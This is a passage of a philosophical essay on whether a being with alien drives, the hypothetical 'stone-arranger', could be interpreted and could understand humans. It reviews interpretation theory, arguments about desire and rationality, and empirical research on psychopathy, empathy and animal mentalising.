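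| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Yes, since it walks to the beach to get stones |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to speak truly and expect this of each other | Yes, in ordinary conversation |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives his sentences their meanings | Yes, since it speaks the local language |
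| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes | Yes, unless it has a reason to hide something |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours | Yes |

According to Lewis, charity about desires requires that some set of basic values would lead to roughly our desires, given our beliefs, and to roughly Karl's, given his. For example, if one woman buys antibiotics and another buys a charm because she thinks charms cure infections, a shared desire for health explains both purchases. But no false belief explains why the stone-arranger cares more about heaps than about people, since it would want heaps even if it knew everything Ruth knows.

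So the stone-arranger fails half of one constraint. Lewis doesn't say how much each constraint counts, but he requires an interpretation to fit them only "more or less". He also says we shouldn't apply charity too strictly, because training can change people's basic values, and he mentions learning to like raw eel. A lifelong passion for heaps is much further from our values than a taste for eel. Still, an interpretation that made sense of everything the stone-arranger said and did would seem better than one on which it had no desires and walked to the beach every morning for no reason.

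Richard Grandy proposed a different principle in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man drinking from a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. It makes much more sense to suppose that Paul has made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him. An interpreter who only wanted to make Paul right would instead take him to mean the man in the garden.

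Under Grandy's principle of humanity, an interpreter should look for relations among beliefs, desires and the world that are as similar as possible to her own. The stone-arranger does well by this standard. It believes there are flat stones on the beach because it saw them there, it goes there because it wants them, and it is disappointed when the tide has covered them. Ruth's trip to the shop for milk can be explained in the same way. If Ruth learned that the stone-arranger's ancestors had chosen mates by the quality of their heaps, she would have the same sort of evolutionary explanation for its desire as we have for why people like sugar. That would answer the objection that she could never see how anyone came to want heaps so much.

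Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a different worry in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) when he wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Just before this, he described arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions. We might master its language and still not understand the people, because we could not find our feet with them. On this reading, we could translate the lion's words and still not know how to take what he said, because his life is so different from ours.

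The townspeople may feel this way about the stone-arranger. They know exactly what it means by "The third stone is wrong," but they can't tell whether to console it, laugh or leave the room. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, though, and improves with practice. People who work with lions can often tell when a lion is hungry, bored or about to attack, without any conversation. In a year or two the townspeople might learn to leave the stone-arranger alone on the day after a storm.

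### Whether the difficulty runs both ways

The stone-arranger might be able to interpret people even if they could not interpret it. If it shares most of Ruth's beliefs, she shares most of its beliefs, but interpretation also depends on how much each side knows and how quickly it learns. A mother can usually tell what her two-year-old wants and what he has misunderstood, while he has no idea why she is filling in a tax return.

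Davidson does not rule out that translation might work in only one direction. When he distinguishes complete from partial failures of translation, he adds in brackets that he will neglect possible asymmetries. Elsewhere in the essay he considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If it only seemed to tell us so, we might begin to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

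This reply would be weaker if the stone-arranger claimed to understand our own language. Suppose it told the vicar every Saturday where Ruth would be the next afternoon and what she would be upset about, and it was nearly always right. The vicar could check this with Ruth. He would have good evidence that the stone-arranger understood her, even if he had never understood what it saw in heaps.

The stone-arranger would have to be careful about interpreting Ruth charitably. If it assumed that she wanted whatever it considers worth wanting, it would conclude that she wanted a heap of stones. It does need some assumptions to infer her goals, as Armstrong argues, but it doesn't have to assume that those goals resemble its own.

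### A saucer of mud

Even if the stone-arranger has beliefs, its passion for heaps might not count as a desire. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that wanting something involves seeing it as desirable in some way. In *Intention* (1957), she imagines a man going up to somebody and saying, "I want a saucer of mud." The listener will probably ask what for. If the man says it isn't for anything, the listener may try to find out what is desirable about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or delightful, or the man just wants something to call his own. If he denies all of these and still says he wants it, the listener will not be able to make sense of him.

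An answer can pass Anscombe's test without describing anything the listener values. She allows even Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil, be thou my good," as long as Satan can say what is good about evil. He might answer that by choosing evil he keeps his will free and submits to nobody.

The stone-arranger can say much more than the man with the mud. It can point out that each stone steadies the one above it, that the colours darken evenly towards the base and that the heap survived the winter. Many people will not care, but they know what it is to like something because it is orderly. Hikers build cairns and gardeners rake gravel into patterns. Ruth herself put her husband's stones in a row. The stone-arranger's drive is very unusual in its strength and in how little room it leaves for anything else, but its object is only slightly strange.

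A harder case for Anscombe is a being that can say nothing in favour of what it pursues. The American philosopher Warren Quinn described one in the early 1990s. A man is in an odd state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want music or news, and he doesn't mind silence. Quinn thought this state moved the man but gave him no reason at all to turn on radios, and didn't make his action sensible even from his own point of view. According to Quinn, a desire gives someone a reason only if it involves seeing something good in what he does.

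Quinn was arguing about reasons, and his example shows that an action can be pointless but still predictable. Anybody who knew about the man's state could predict what he would do in a room with three silent radios. The man could also predict other people. He might know that his wife would turn the radios off again because she had a headache. Even if Quinn is right that the man's urge is not really a desire, the man still has a mind, since he has plenty of ordinary beliefs and desires.

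The objection could be stronger against a being that had only such urges. If it gathered stones as a moth flies at a lamp, without expecting any result or caring whether it succeeded, there would be little reason to call it an agent. But the stone-arranger compares beaches, saves good stones for later and gives up an afternoon's sleep to repair a heap. It can also conclude that it was wrong about a heap and start again. Nobody could describe this behavior well without saying that it wants the heap to turn out a certain way.

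### A man who does not mind Tuesdays

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, imagined a man who has an intelligible concern for his future pains and pleasures but arbitrarily excludes those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

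Suppose a dentist offers this man an extraction on Tuesday without an anaesthetic, which would hurt 9 out of 10, or one on Wednesday with an anaesthetic, which would hurt 2. He gives Tuesday's pain no weight, so he compares 0 with 2 and picks Tuesday. The receptionist assumes at first that he works on Wednesdays. But he later turns down a painless Thursday appointment for a painful Tuesday one that is an hour longer and only slightly more convenient. After years of similar choices, she can work out that he ignores pain on Tuesdays. She may think he is mad, but she can predict which appointment he will choose.

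To call the man irrational, Parfit has to suppose that he really has this preference. So the example would support the claim that a being with pointless preferences is mistaken about what matters, but not the stronger claim that it has no preferences at all.

The American philosopher Sharon Street disputes even that. In a 2009 paper, she defends what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, whose bizarre values fit together perfectly and involve no factual errors. On her view, which she calls constructivism, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values. Some consistency is part of having values at all. If a woman claimed to want a certain stone and knew she could get it only by going to the beach, but saw no reason at all to go, we would doubt that she wanted it. But this consistency doesn't require her to want any particular kind of thing.

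*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes two versions of the Tuesday man that Street asks us to imagine in detail. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it, as if two people were at war over one body. In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while it is happening. He feels the pain but is detached from it, somewhat like a monk walking on hot coals, so he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. When we imagine him like this, his choice of Tuesday seems less irrational.

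Chappell replies that Indy has changed the subject, because his preferences may be responding to how pain affects him rather than to the day. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one morning that he had stopped minding pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. To test whether the day itself matters to him, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will make Tuesday's experience just like suffering on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

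Chappell's case is a better test of Parfit's claim than Indy is. But whichever of them is right about rationality, both accept that someone could knowingly choose the greater suffering because it falls on a Tuesday. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) makes the more general objection that Street's view is really a form of relativism. If it is, Ruth and the stone-arranger may each be right only by their own standards, but each could still learn the other's. Even if the stone-arranger's values were mistaken, arbitrary or bad, it could still know that Ruth's are different.

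### Martian pain

One could also argue that the stone-arranger is unintelligible because its inner states are too unlike ours to be emotions. Lewis's essay *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) describes a Martian whose body works differently from ours. If you pinch him, fluid inflates many small cavities in his feet, whereas in a human, nerves would fire. But this happens when something injures him, and it makes him groan and try to get away. Lewis thinks the Martian is in pain, because his state has the causes and effects of pain.

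The madman in Lewis's essay is a human whose brain sometimes enters the same state as other people's when they are in pain. In him, moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes this state, which turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis thinks the madman is also in pain, because in most humans that state has the usual causes and effects of pain. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) compares this to a faulty pocket calculator, in which a certain state of the circuits still means that a particular number is in register 17, even though it no longer has its normal effects.

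A Martian widow could therefore grieve. If her husband's death inflated the cavities in her feet, and this kept her awake, made her cry out at his name and drew her back to his grave, Lewis would call it grief. He would also say it felt like grief, because he held that what makes a state pain also determines how it feels. Philosophers who think feelings have a further inner quality would disagree, but they need not deny that she has a mind.

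The stone-arranger's difference from us is more troublesome than the Martian's. Its brain might be made of exactly the same materials as a human one, but its drives have different causes and effects. When a heap collapses, the stone-arranger becomes agitated, can't settle to anything else and starts to rebuild. This is partly like grief and partly like the frustration of a man whose shelf has fallen down. We can't use a human name for the state, as we can for the madman's, because the stone-arranger isn't an exceptional member of a species in which that state is normally grief. Lewis says that if Karl were a unique being, we would have to interpret him on his own, but that if he has a species, we should look for the interpretation that fits the whole species best. For a stone-arranger, that interpretation might include states for which English has no word.

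Which human words apply also depends on what an emotion is. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, separates how an emotion feels, what it does to the body and what judgement or attitude it involves. He argues that judgement is what matters for anger, so an intelligent machine without feelings could be angry, though not in a rage. If he is right, the stone-arranger is angry when it judges that a child has wronged it by kicking over a heap, even if its pulse never changes. If feeling or bodily upset is essential, it may only be in a similar state. But this dispute is about what to call the state, since the stone-arranger will move its next heap out of the child's reach either way.

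### Damasio's patients

One argument that agents need emotions comes from neurology. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a man he calls Elliot, who lost part of this region when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could no longer manage his time. He lost his job and savings, and was unmoved by any of it.

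Damasio offered another such patient a choice of two dates for his next appointment. The man took out his diary and spent nearly half an hour weighing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine and put the diary away. Damasio argues that emotions normally mark some options as good or bad before we begin to reason about them. He calls these signals somatic markers because he thinks they are often changes in the body or the brain's record of such changes. On his account, a person without them has too much to consider and nothing to end the deliberation.

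Damasio and his colleagues, led by Antoine Bechara, developed the Iowa Gambling Task to test this. Players choose cards from four decks. In two decks, each card wins $100, but every ten cards include losses totaling $1,250. In the other two, each card wins only $50, but the losses total only $250.

High-paying decks, per ten cards: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

Low-paying decks, per ten cards: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

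Healthy players usually drift towards the low-paying decks. Patients with the ventromedial damage tended to keep choosing from the high-paying ones, some even after they could explain that those decks were bad. In a 1997 version, healthy players, but not the patients, began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they knew it was bad.

Other researchers have questioned almost every part of this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better, so they may have relied on that knowledge rather than on a bodily warning. People with spinal injuries that block much of their bodily feeling have also done about as well at the task as other people. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of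 wins, so players have to unlearn a first impression. When they rearranged the cards so the losses came early, patients with the same kind of brain damage did as well as healthy players.

The card game is therefore poor evidence that nobody can choose sensibly without emotion. The appointment story is more striking, but it involves one man, whose brain damage may have affected more than his emotions. He also willingly stopped deliberating as soon as somebody gave him an answer, which fits poorly with the claim that only emotion can end deliberation. A rule such as "If two dates seem about equally good, take the earlier one" would have ended it just as well.

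An essay on robots published by IAI extends Damasio's idea to any autonomous agent. It grants that a shopper needs no emotion to choose a £1 loaf over the same loaf at £2, but argues that a robot with endless options would never finish deliberating without something like emotions. An agent does need some way to stop deliberating, and it needs to care about something, or it would have no reason to prefer the cheaper loaf. But neither need requires fear, affection or grief. If "something like emotions" covers any drive that makes some things matter more than others, the claim is plausible, and the stone-arranger already has such a drive.

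The argument from Damasio's patients concerns drives that are absent or no longer guide a person's choices, but the stone-arranger has a very strong drive that guides most of what it does. If Damasio offered it the same two appointments, it would check the tides and choose the one that left it free at low water, when the best stones are exposed. It might struggle with choices that didn't affect its heaps, such as which soup to order, but it could settle those by tossing a coin.

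## What psychopathy shows about understanding without shared feeling

People with psychopathy are the usual human example of understanding people without feeling for them. They are better known for harming others, unlike Damasio's patients, who mostly harmed themselves. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. Clinicians usually diagnose it in prisons, with a checklist that they score from an interview and the prisoner's records. Estimates range from 1% to 4.5% of adults and from 10% to 35% of prisoners. Researchers use questionnaires to measure milder versions of the traits in people who have never been arrested.

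A swindler might be able to tell which widow in town is loneliest and feel nothing for her as he takes her savings. If such people exist, understanding someone doesn't require fellow feeling, and perhaps the stone-arranger could understand Ruth in the same way. But researchers disagree about whether people with psychopathy understand others this well.

### Blair's claim

The psychologist James Blair argued that psychopathy impairs affective empathy but leaves people fairly good at working out what others think. On his account, most children find another child's fear or sadness unpleasant, so they learn to avoid causing it. A child who doesn't find it unpleasant may never learn this, even if he knows exactly what the other child is thinking. In 1996 Blair and colleagues gave 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 others stories about people's thoughts and intentions, and the two groups understood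 them about equally well. In 2003 a team that included Blair found that psychopathic people showed no deficit on a test in which they chose words for people's states of mind from photographs of their eyes.

According to Sharp and Vanwoerden (2014), after results like these Blair placed the problem in "emotional empathy", which researchers measured partly by testing whether people could recognise fear and sadness. But recognising that someone is frightened is a kind of understanding, called affective theory of mind. An earlier review had found that people with more psychopathic traits are somewhat worse at recognising emotions, including emotions other than fear and sadness, mainly from faces. So even the evidence for Blair's claim suggests that people with these traits have some trouble understanding feelings as well as sharing them.

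If a group does badly on a test of shared feeling but normally on a test of understanding, the tests might draw on separate abilities, or the test of shared feeling might just be harder. The second explanation becomes much less likely if another group shows the reverse pattern. Psychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation. In research on psychopathy, the other group is usually autistic people.

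### Comparisons with autism

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, meaning serious conduct problems with callousness, and 23 had conduct problems without much callousness. Another 21 were autistic, and 31 were comparison boys from ordinary schools.

The researchers asked the boys to imagine hurting another boy, for example to get something they wanted, and to rate how much they would care that they had made him feel bad. They also asked how much fear, guilt and other emotions the boys would feel in various situations. One test of understanding used a story in which a boy hides some chocolate in his bag while a girl is out of sight. Participants said where she thought the chocolate was. They then learned that she had been watching through the window, and said where the boy thought she would look.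 In the other test, participants described cartoons in which one triangle might be trying to trick another.

| Group | Fear they would feel (1 to 4) | Chocolate story (out of 14) | Triangles (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic tendencies | 2.28 | 14.00 | 12.26 |
| Conduct problems only | 2.54 | 13.65 | 13.16 |
| Autistic | 3.09 | 13.20 | 11.19 |
| Comparison | 2.90 | 13.93 | 13.75 |

In a study by Jones and colleagues, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would feel less fear than comparison boys, and would care less about the feelings of someone they hurt to get something. They did not score significantly worse on either test of understanding. Autistic boys scored worse on both tests, but their answers about fear and victims were much like the comparison boys' answers. The researchers concluded that psychopathic tendencies involve difficulty responding to other people's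 distress, while autism involves difficulty knowing what other people think.

But the evidence that the callous boys understood others normally is weak. They all got full marks on the chocolate story, which was too easy to reveal whether they would have struggled with something harder. On the triangles, they scored 1.5 points below the comparison boys and only 1.1 above the autistic boys. The gap with the comparison boys was about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically vary. With groups this small, a study would often miss a real difference of that size.

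The questions about victims also measured something closer to sympathy than affective empathy, because a boy can care about hurting someone without sharing the victim's pain. In the stories where another boy had provoked them, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about being punished. Some may not have cared much about consequences of any kind, or may have wanted to sound tough.

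Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting empathy*, looked for the same pattern in 110 healthy adults, using questionnaires about psychopathic and autistic traits. Participants described triangle cartoons like those the boys saw. To measure shared feeling, the researchers showed them faces with various expressions and asked them to rate their own feelings on a scale of nine cartoon figures, from smiling to sad. A negative correlation below means that people with more of the trait scored lower:

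| Trait | Sharing feelings | Understanding the triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| Autistic | −0.10 | −0.21 |

Only the −0.26 and −0.21 correlations were statistically significant, as Lockwood and colleagues had predicted. But to show a double dissociation, the two correlations in each row should also differ from each other. That difference is barely significant for psychopathic traits, and for autistic traits the difference between −0.10 and −0.21 could easily be due to chance. The two abilities also weren't fully separate, since people who shared more of the feelings they saw tended to understand the triangles better, with a correlation of 0.40.

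Lockwood and colleagues also measured alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own feelings, which might have explained why people with psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less. People with more alexithymia did share others' feelings less, but this did not account for the link with psychopathic traits. Alexithymia also did not predict how well people understood the triangles. This is weak evidence against the idea that people need good insight into their own feelings to understand others, at least when they are interpreting the triangles' actions.

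Autistic people may do badly on these tests partly because non-autistic people made them, as the double empathy problem would suggest. This possibility further weakens the evidence from autism for the dissociation.

### Evidence from brain damage

In 2009, Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues looked for a double dissociation by comparing two groups of patients with brain damage. One group had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, towards the side of the frontal lobe, and the other had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Damasio studied. They also tested healthy people and people with damage further back in the brain. Participants filled in an empathy questionnaire, identified emotions, and answered questions about what one character believed about another's beliefs.

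Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus reported less emotional empathy and were worse at identifying emotions, but they could follow the characters' beliefs. Patients with ventromedial damage had the opposite problem. This is more direct evidence of separate systems than the comparisons with autism, because most of these patients had developed normally before their injuries. But each group with brain damage had at most about a dozen patients, and the measure of emotional empathy relied on self-report.

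In a 2010 study, Shamay-Tsoory's team tested offenders with psychopathic tendencies using a cartoon face called Yoni, surrounded by pictures of objects or other faces. Participants used Yoni's gaze and expression to work out what he was thinking about or what he loved. The offenders had trouble with the questions about feelings but not with those about thoughts, and patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes showed the same pattern. If this result is typical, psychopathy impairs the part of mentalising that deals with feelings but not the part that deals with thoughts. The swindler would know that the widow believed his story about the bank, but he would be worse at recognising how she felt about it.

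### How large the deficit is

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. It excluded studies that only tested whether people could name basic emotions from faces. Overall, people with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse at mentalising. The correlation was −0.126 (95% interval −0.168 to −0.083), so chance is a poor explanation.

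A correlation of this size is hard to notice in everyday life. Psychopathic traits would account for about 1.6% of the variation in people's scores, since 0.126 squared is 0.016. If we picked two people at random and guessed that the one with more psychopathic traits would do worse on the test, we would be right about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if we tossed a coin.

Song and colleagues did not find the division that the Yoni study suggests. The correlation was −0.146 for tests about thoughts and −0.118 for tests about feelings, and the difference was not significant. The correlation was about the same when they included only tests that require people to attribute a mental state to someone and distinguish it from their own.

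The results are less certain for prisoners and patients, the kind of people Blair's claim was originally about. In studies that drew only on prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −0.107, with an interval from −0.237 to 0.023. That range is consistent with no deficit and with one nearly twice as large as the overall average.

Song and colleagues' review also helps explain why early studies found no deficit. A study would need about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size, and the typical study had only about a 22% chance. With 50 participants in his 1996 study, Blair would probably have missed a small deficit.

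The deficit may depend on which psychopathic traits a person has. Song and colleagues found the deficit slightly larger for traits such as manipulativeness and callousness (−0.130) than for impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour (−0.112). They also cite a 2022 review by Campos and colleagues, which concluded that psychopathic traits differ in how they relate to both cognitive and affective empathy.

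A deficit this small still supports the view that understanding others is partly separate from sharing their feelings. Psychopathy is defined partly by callousness and a lack of empathy, so if people understood others only by sharing their feelings, we would expect those with more psychopathic traits to be much worse at understanding others. They are only slightly worse, and many of them would do better than many people with fewer of the traits. Among the adults whom Lockwood and colleagues tested, those with more of the traits tended to share others' feelings less, but the traits had almost no link with how well people understood the triangles. Something other than a lack of shared feeling may also explain some of the deficit. In Jones and colleagues' study, for example, the boys with psychopathic tendencies had an average IQ of 87, compared with 100 in the comparison group, although the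 main results remained after the researchers allowed for this difference.

But these studies tell us less about someone who shares no feelings at all, because even the link between psychopathic traits and sharing feelings was modest in Lockwood and colleagues' study. A man who shares feelings a little less than average may still share enough of them to understand people. The stone-arranger can't share Ruth's grief at all, so to predict how well it would understand her, we would have to extend the trend far beyond the people in these studies.

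Some people with psychopathy may work out what others feel in a different way. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, describes two studies in which people with psychopathy or callous traits judged others' feelings as accurately as the comparison group but had different brain activity. In one, callous adolescents had a weaker amygdala response while judging how cartoon characters felt. We would expect something like this if they were relying on knowledge about feelings instead of their own reactions. However, the researchers measured activity over the whole trial, so the weaker response may reflect the adolescents' first reaction to the cartoon rather than how they judged it.

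### Deliberate and automatic perspective-taking

People with psychopathy might be able to take another person's point of view but seldom bother. In 2018 Lindsay Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers tested this with 106 male prisoners. In their task, a cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on the walls, and participants say how many dots they see themselves or how many the figure sees.

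Suppose there are two dots on the wall in front of the figure and one on the wall behind him. He sees two dots, but people asked how many he sees answer more slowly than they would if all three were in front of him, because their own view interferes. Psychologists call this egocentric interference. Participants are also asked how many dots they see themselves. The answer is three, and the figure's view is irrelevant, but people are usually slower here too, as if they had worked out what he sees without meaning to. This is called altercentric interference, and Drayton and colleagues took it as a sign of automatic perspective-taking.

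When asked about the figure's view, more psychopathic prisoners answered much as the others did, and their own view interfered about as much. They could take his perspective when they had to. But when they were asked about their own view, the figure's view slowed them down less than it slowed the others. Prisoners who were slowed less in this way also tended to have more assault charges.

*Thinking about Others' Minds* describes a similar pattern in boys with conduct problems and callous traits, who seem to have the basic ability to mentalise but use it less. It also reports Drayton and colleagues' suggestion that this could help people with psychopathy avoid thinking about the emotional consequences of what they do. For example, a man with psychopathy might carefully consider his neighbour's point of view when selling her a car but not when parking across her drive.

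The same thing could happen to the stone-arranger. If someone asked it whether Ruth would mind losing a stone, it might give the right answer every time. But when it needed one more flat grey stone, the question might not occur to it. This would matter more for respect than for prediction, because the stone-arranger can't give weight to Ruth's wishes while choosing stones unless it thinks of them then.

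However, researchers disagree about whether the dot task measures mentalising. The figure faces one wall, which may simply draw participants' attention to the dots on it. In 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow, and participants slowed down just as much, even though an arrow can't see anything. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* draws the conclusion in its title from data on adults, schoolchildren and children who had only recently gained their sight. Rodriguez, Montandon and colleagues (2022) say in *Cognitive and Emotional Determinants of Automatic Perspective Taking in Healthy Adults* that the causes of the effect are still debated.

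If the arrow explanation is right, Drayton and colleagues may have found that psychopathic prisoners are harder to distract. That would fit Joseph Newman's theory that people with psychopathy tend to ignore anything outside their current goal, including warnings that would save them from punishment. Giving prisoners both versions of the task would help decide between the explanations. If the more psychopathic ones also ignored the arrow, the original result would probably have little to do with other minds. Their ability to answer questions about the figure's view would still be some evidence that they can take another perspective deliberately, but counting the dots someone can see is much easier than working out why a widow has stopped opening her post.

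### A study in which callous people did better

A 2025 study by Gillespie and Abu-Akel, *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, appeared to show that callousness helps people understand others. The researchers tested 92 healthy adults, mostly young women. Participants watched a 15-minute film about four friends who meet for dinner, flirt, and insult and misunderstand each other. They then answered 45 questions about what the characters were thinking or feeling. The different kinds of wrong answers let the researchers tell whether someone had missed a character's state of mind or read too much into it.

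A questionnaire measured boldness, disinhibition and meanness, which includes callousness and a lack of empathy. People who scored ten points higher for meanness tended to make about two fewer errors overall, and the average participant made between ten and eleven. Higher scorers made fewer errors about thoughts and read too much into situations less often, but their number of errors about feelings did not differ significantly. Gillespie and Abu-Akel suggest that adults with these traits may rely more on reasoning and less on emotion to understand people.

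But the meanness scores are surprisingly high. The scale has 19 items, each scored from 0 to 3, so the maximum is 57, and these participants averaged 43.98. Patients in Dutch forensic institutions averaged only 16.12 on the same scale in *Further Evidence for Reliability and Validity of the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* (van Dongen, Drislane and colleagues, 2016). It would be very odd if a group of mostly female students and other young adults were far meaner than forensic patients.

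One explanation is that the scores were the wrong way round, so that a high number meant less meanness. We can check how well this fits by subtracting each average from the maximum for its scale:

| Scale | Average in the 2025 study | The same average reversed | Dutch community adults | Dutch forensic patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | 26.10 | 30.90 | 31.08 | 30.59 |
| Meanness | 43.98 | 13.02 | 12.26 | 16.12 |
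| Disinhibition | 40.84 | 19.16 | 11.46 | 26.66 |

The reversed averages for boldness and meanness are very close to those of the Dutch community adults, and the reversed average for disinhibition is at least below the forensic patients'. Gillespie and Abu-Akel mention that another community sample had similar averages, but that sample's average for boldness was 49.3, far from 26.10. Its averages would look ordinary if its researchers had scored each item from 1 to 4. The 2025 study can't have used that scoring, because one participant scored 4 for disinhibition and the lowest possible score would have been 20.

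If the scores were reversed, meaner people made more errors. That would agree with Song and colleagues' review and with Sharp and Vanwoerden's study, which used the same film with adolescents in a psychiatric hospital and found that the more callous ones read too much into situations more often. The reversal is only an inference from the averages, and the raw data aren't public. But until someone with access to the data checks the scoring, the study is poor evidence that callous people understand others better.

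### Weakened feeling and alien feeling

Even if people with psychopathy understood others perfectly, they would not be much like the stone-arranger. They want money, comfort, sex and admiration, and they get bored and angry. In Jones and colleagues' study, the boys with psychopathic tendencies expected to feel about as much happiness, disgust and embarrassment as the other boys. They expected less fear, but their average rating was still 2.28 on a scale where 1 meant none. The boys had also grown up among people who talked about feelings and expected them to have the usual ones.

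So a swindler can draw on his own mind for much of what he needs to know. He has wanted things he couldn't afford and enjoyed being flattered, so he can imagine which offer would tempt a widow and which compliment would please her. Simulation theorists can easily accept this, since simulating someone doesn't require caring about her. To test their view, we would need people who lack the feeling they are trying to understand. The patients who have never felt pain fit that description better than most people with psychopathy do.

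*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* scanned prisoners' brains while they looked at pictures of painful injuries. When highly psychopathic prisoners imagined the injury happening to themselves, the brain regions that usually respond to pain responded typically. When they imagined it happening to somebody else, the response was abnormal. These men knew what pain was like and could imagine it, but other people's pain did not affect them in the usual way. Unlike these prisoners, who had felt pain themselves, the stone-arranger would have to learn about Ruth's grief without ever having felt grief.

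Psychopathy also includes more than a lack of fellow feeling, so it is a poor guide to how the stone-arranger would behave. When they hurt someone to get what they wanted, the boys with psychopathic tendencies valued being the boss more than the comparison boys did. A being with no affection for anyone need not want to dominate people or enjoy deceiving them. The stone-arranger might mistake Ruth's beach stones for a heap and have no interest in her savings.

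## What animals and language models show

People with psychopathy and the patients who cannot feel pain have most human feelings and grew up among other people. Many animals have much less in common with us. A language model, a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word in huge amounts of human writing, has no body and had no childhood. If animals or language models can mentalise, then mentalising is less likely to require human-like emotions.

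### Apes watching a man with a stick

In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their gaze. In one film, a man watches someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The apes had already seen the man hit whichever haystack the costumed figure was in. This time he goes indoors to fetch a stick, and while he is away the figure moves to the other haystack and then runs off. An ape that expects the man to act on his false belief should look at the haystack where he last saw the figure, even though both are now empty.

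Of the 30 apes that looked at one of the haystacks, 20 looked first at the one the man should have chosen. In a second film, the man was looking for a stone in one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box. Guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time in the first experiment and 2% in the second. The researchers also varied the films so that an ape could not do well just by looking at the first or last hiding place.

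This method has a poor record with humans. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to repeat four well-known experiments that used people's eye movements to test whether they understood false beliefs. They reliably got the original result in only one, and it disappeared when they corrected flaws in that experiment's design. Krupenye and Kano may still be right about the apes, but their result needs support from other laboratories.

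Like children in the Sally-Anne test, the apes might have passed just by following a rule about behaviour, such as "people go back to where a thing was when they last faced it". Daniel Povinelli and others argue that this problem affects nearly every test of mentalising in animals. An animal can work out what somebody sees or believes only from things it can observe, such as which way his head is turned, so a rule that links those things directly to behaviour will make the same prediction as reasoning about his mind.

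Kano's team tried to exclude such rules in 2019 with a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some of their 47 apes had learned up close that they could see through it, while others had been given an opaque version. All of them then watched a film in which a man saw an object go under one of two boxes and ducked behind a barrier that looked the same. While he was there, someone moved the object and then took it away. Only the apes that had been given the opaque barrier looked towards the box where he had last seen the object. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule about the man's visible behaviour can't explain the difference. The apes might still have used a rule about people whose view is blocked, but having that rule would already involve something close to an idea of seeing.

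The barrier experiment is good evidence that apes mentalise, but it doesn't show that they could understand a mind very different from their own. The apes apparently used what they had seen through the barrier to judge what the man could see, as simulation theorists would expect. But they drew on their eyesight, not on an emotion, and the stone-arranger can see too.

### Ravens, jays and what a rival wants

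Ravens hide spare food and steal one another's. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner gave ten ravens food to hide in a room with a window into the room next door. When the window was open and another raven was watching, the birds hid their food faster and went back to it less often than when a cover blocked the window. Hiding food this way makes it harder to find. The ravens then learned to look through a peephole in the cover to see where a person was hiding food next door.

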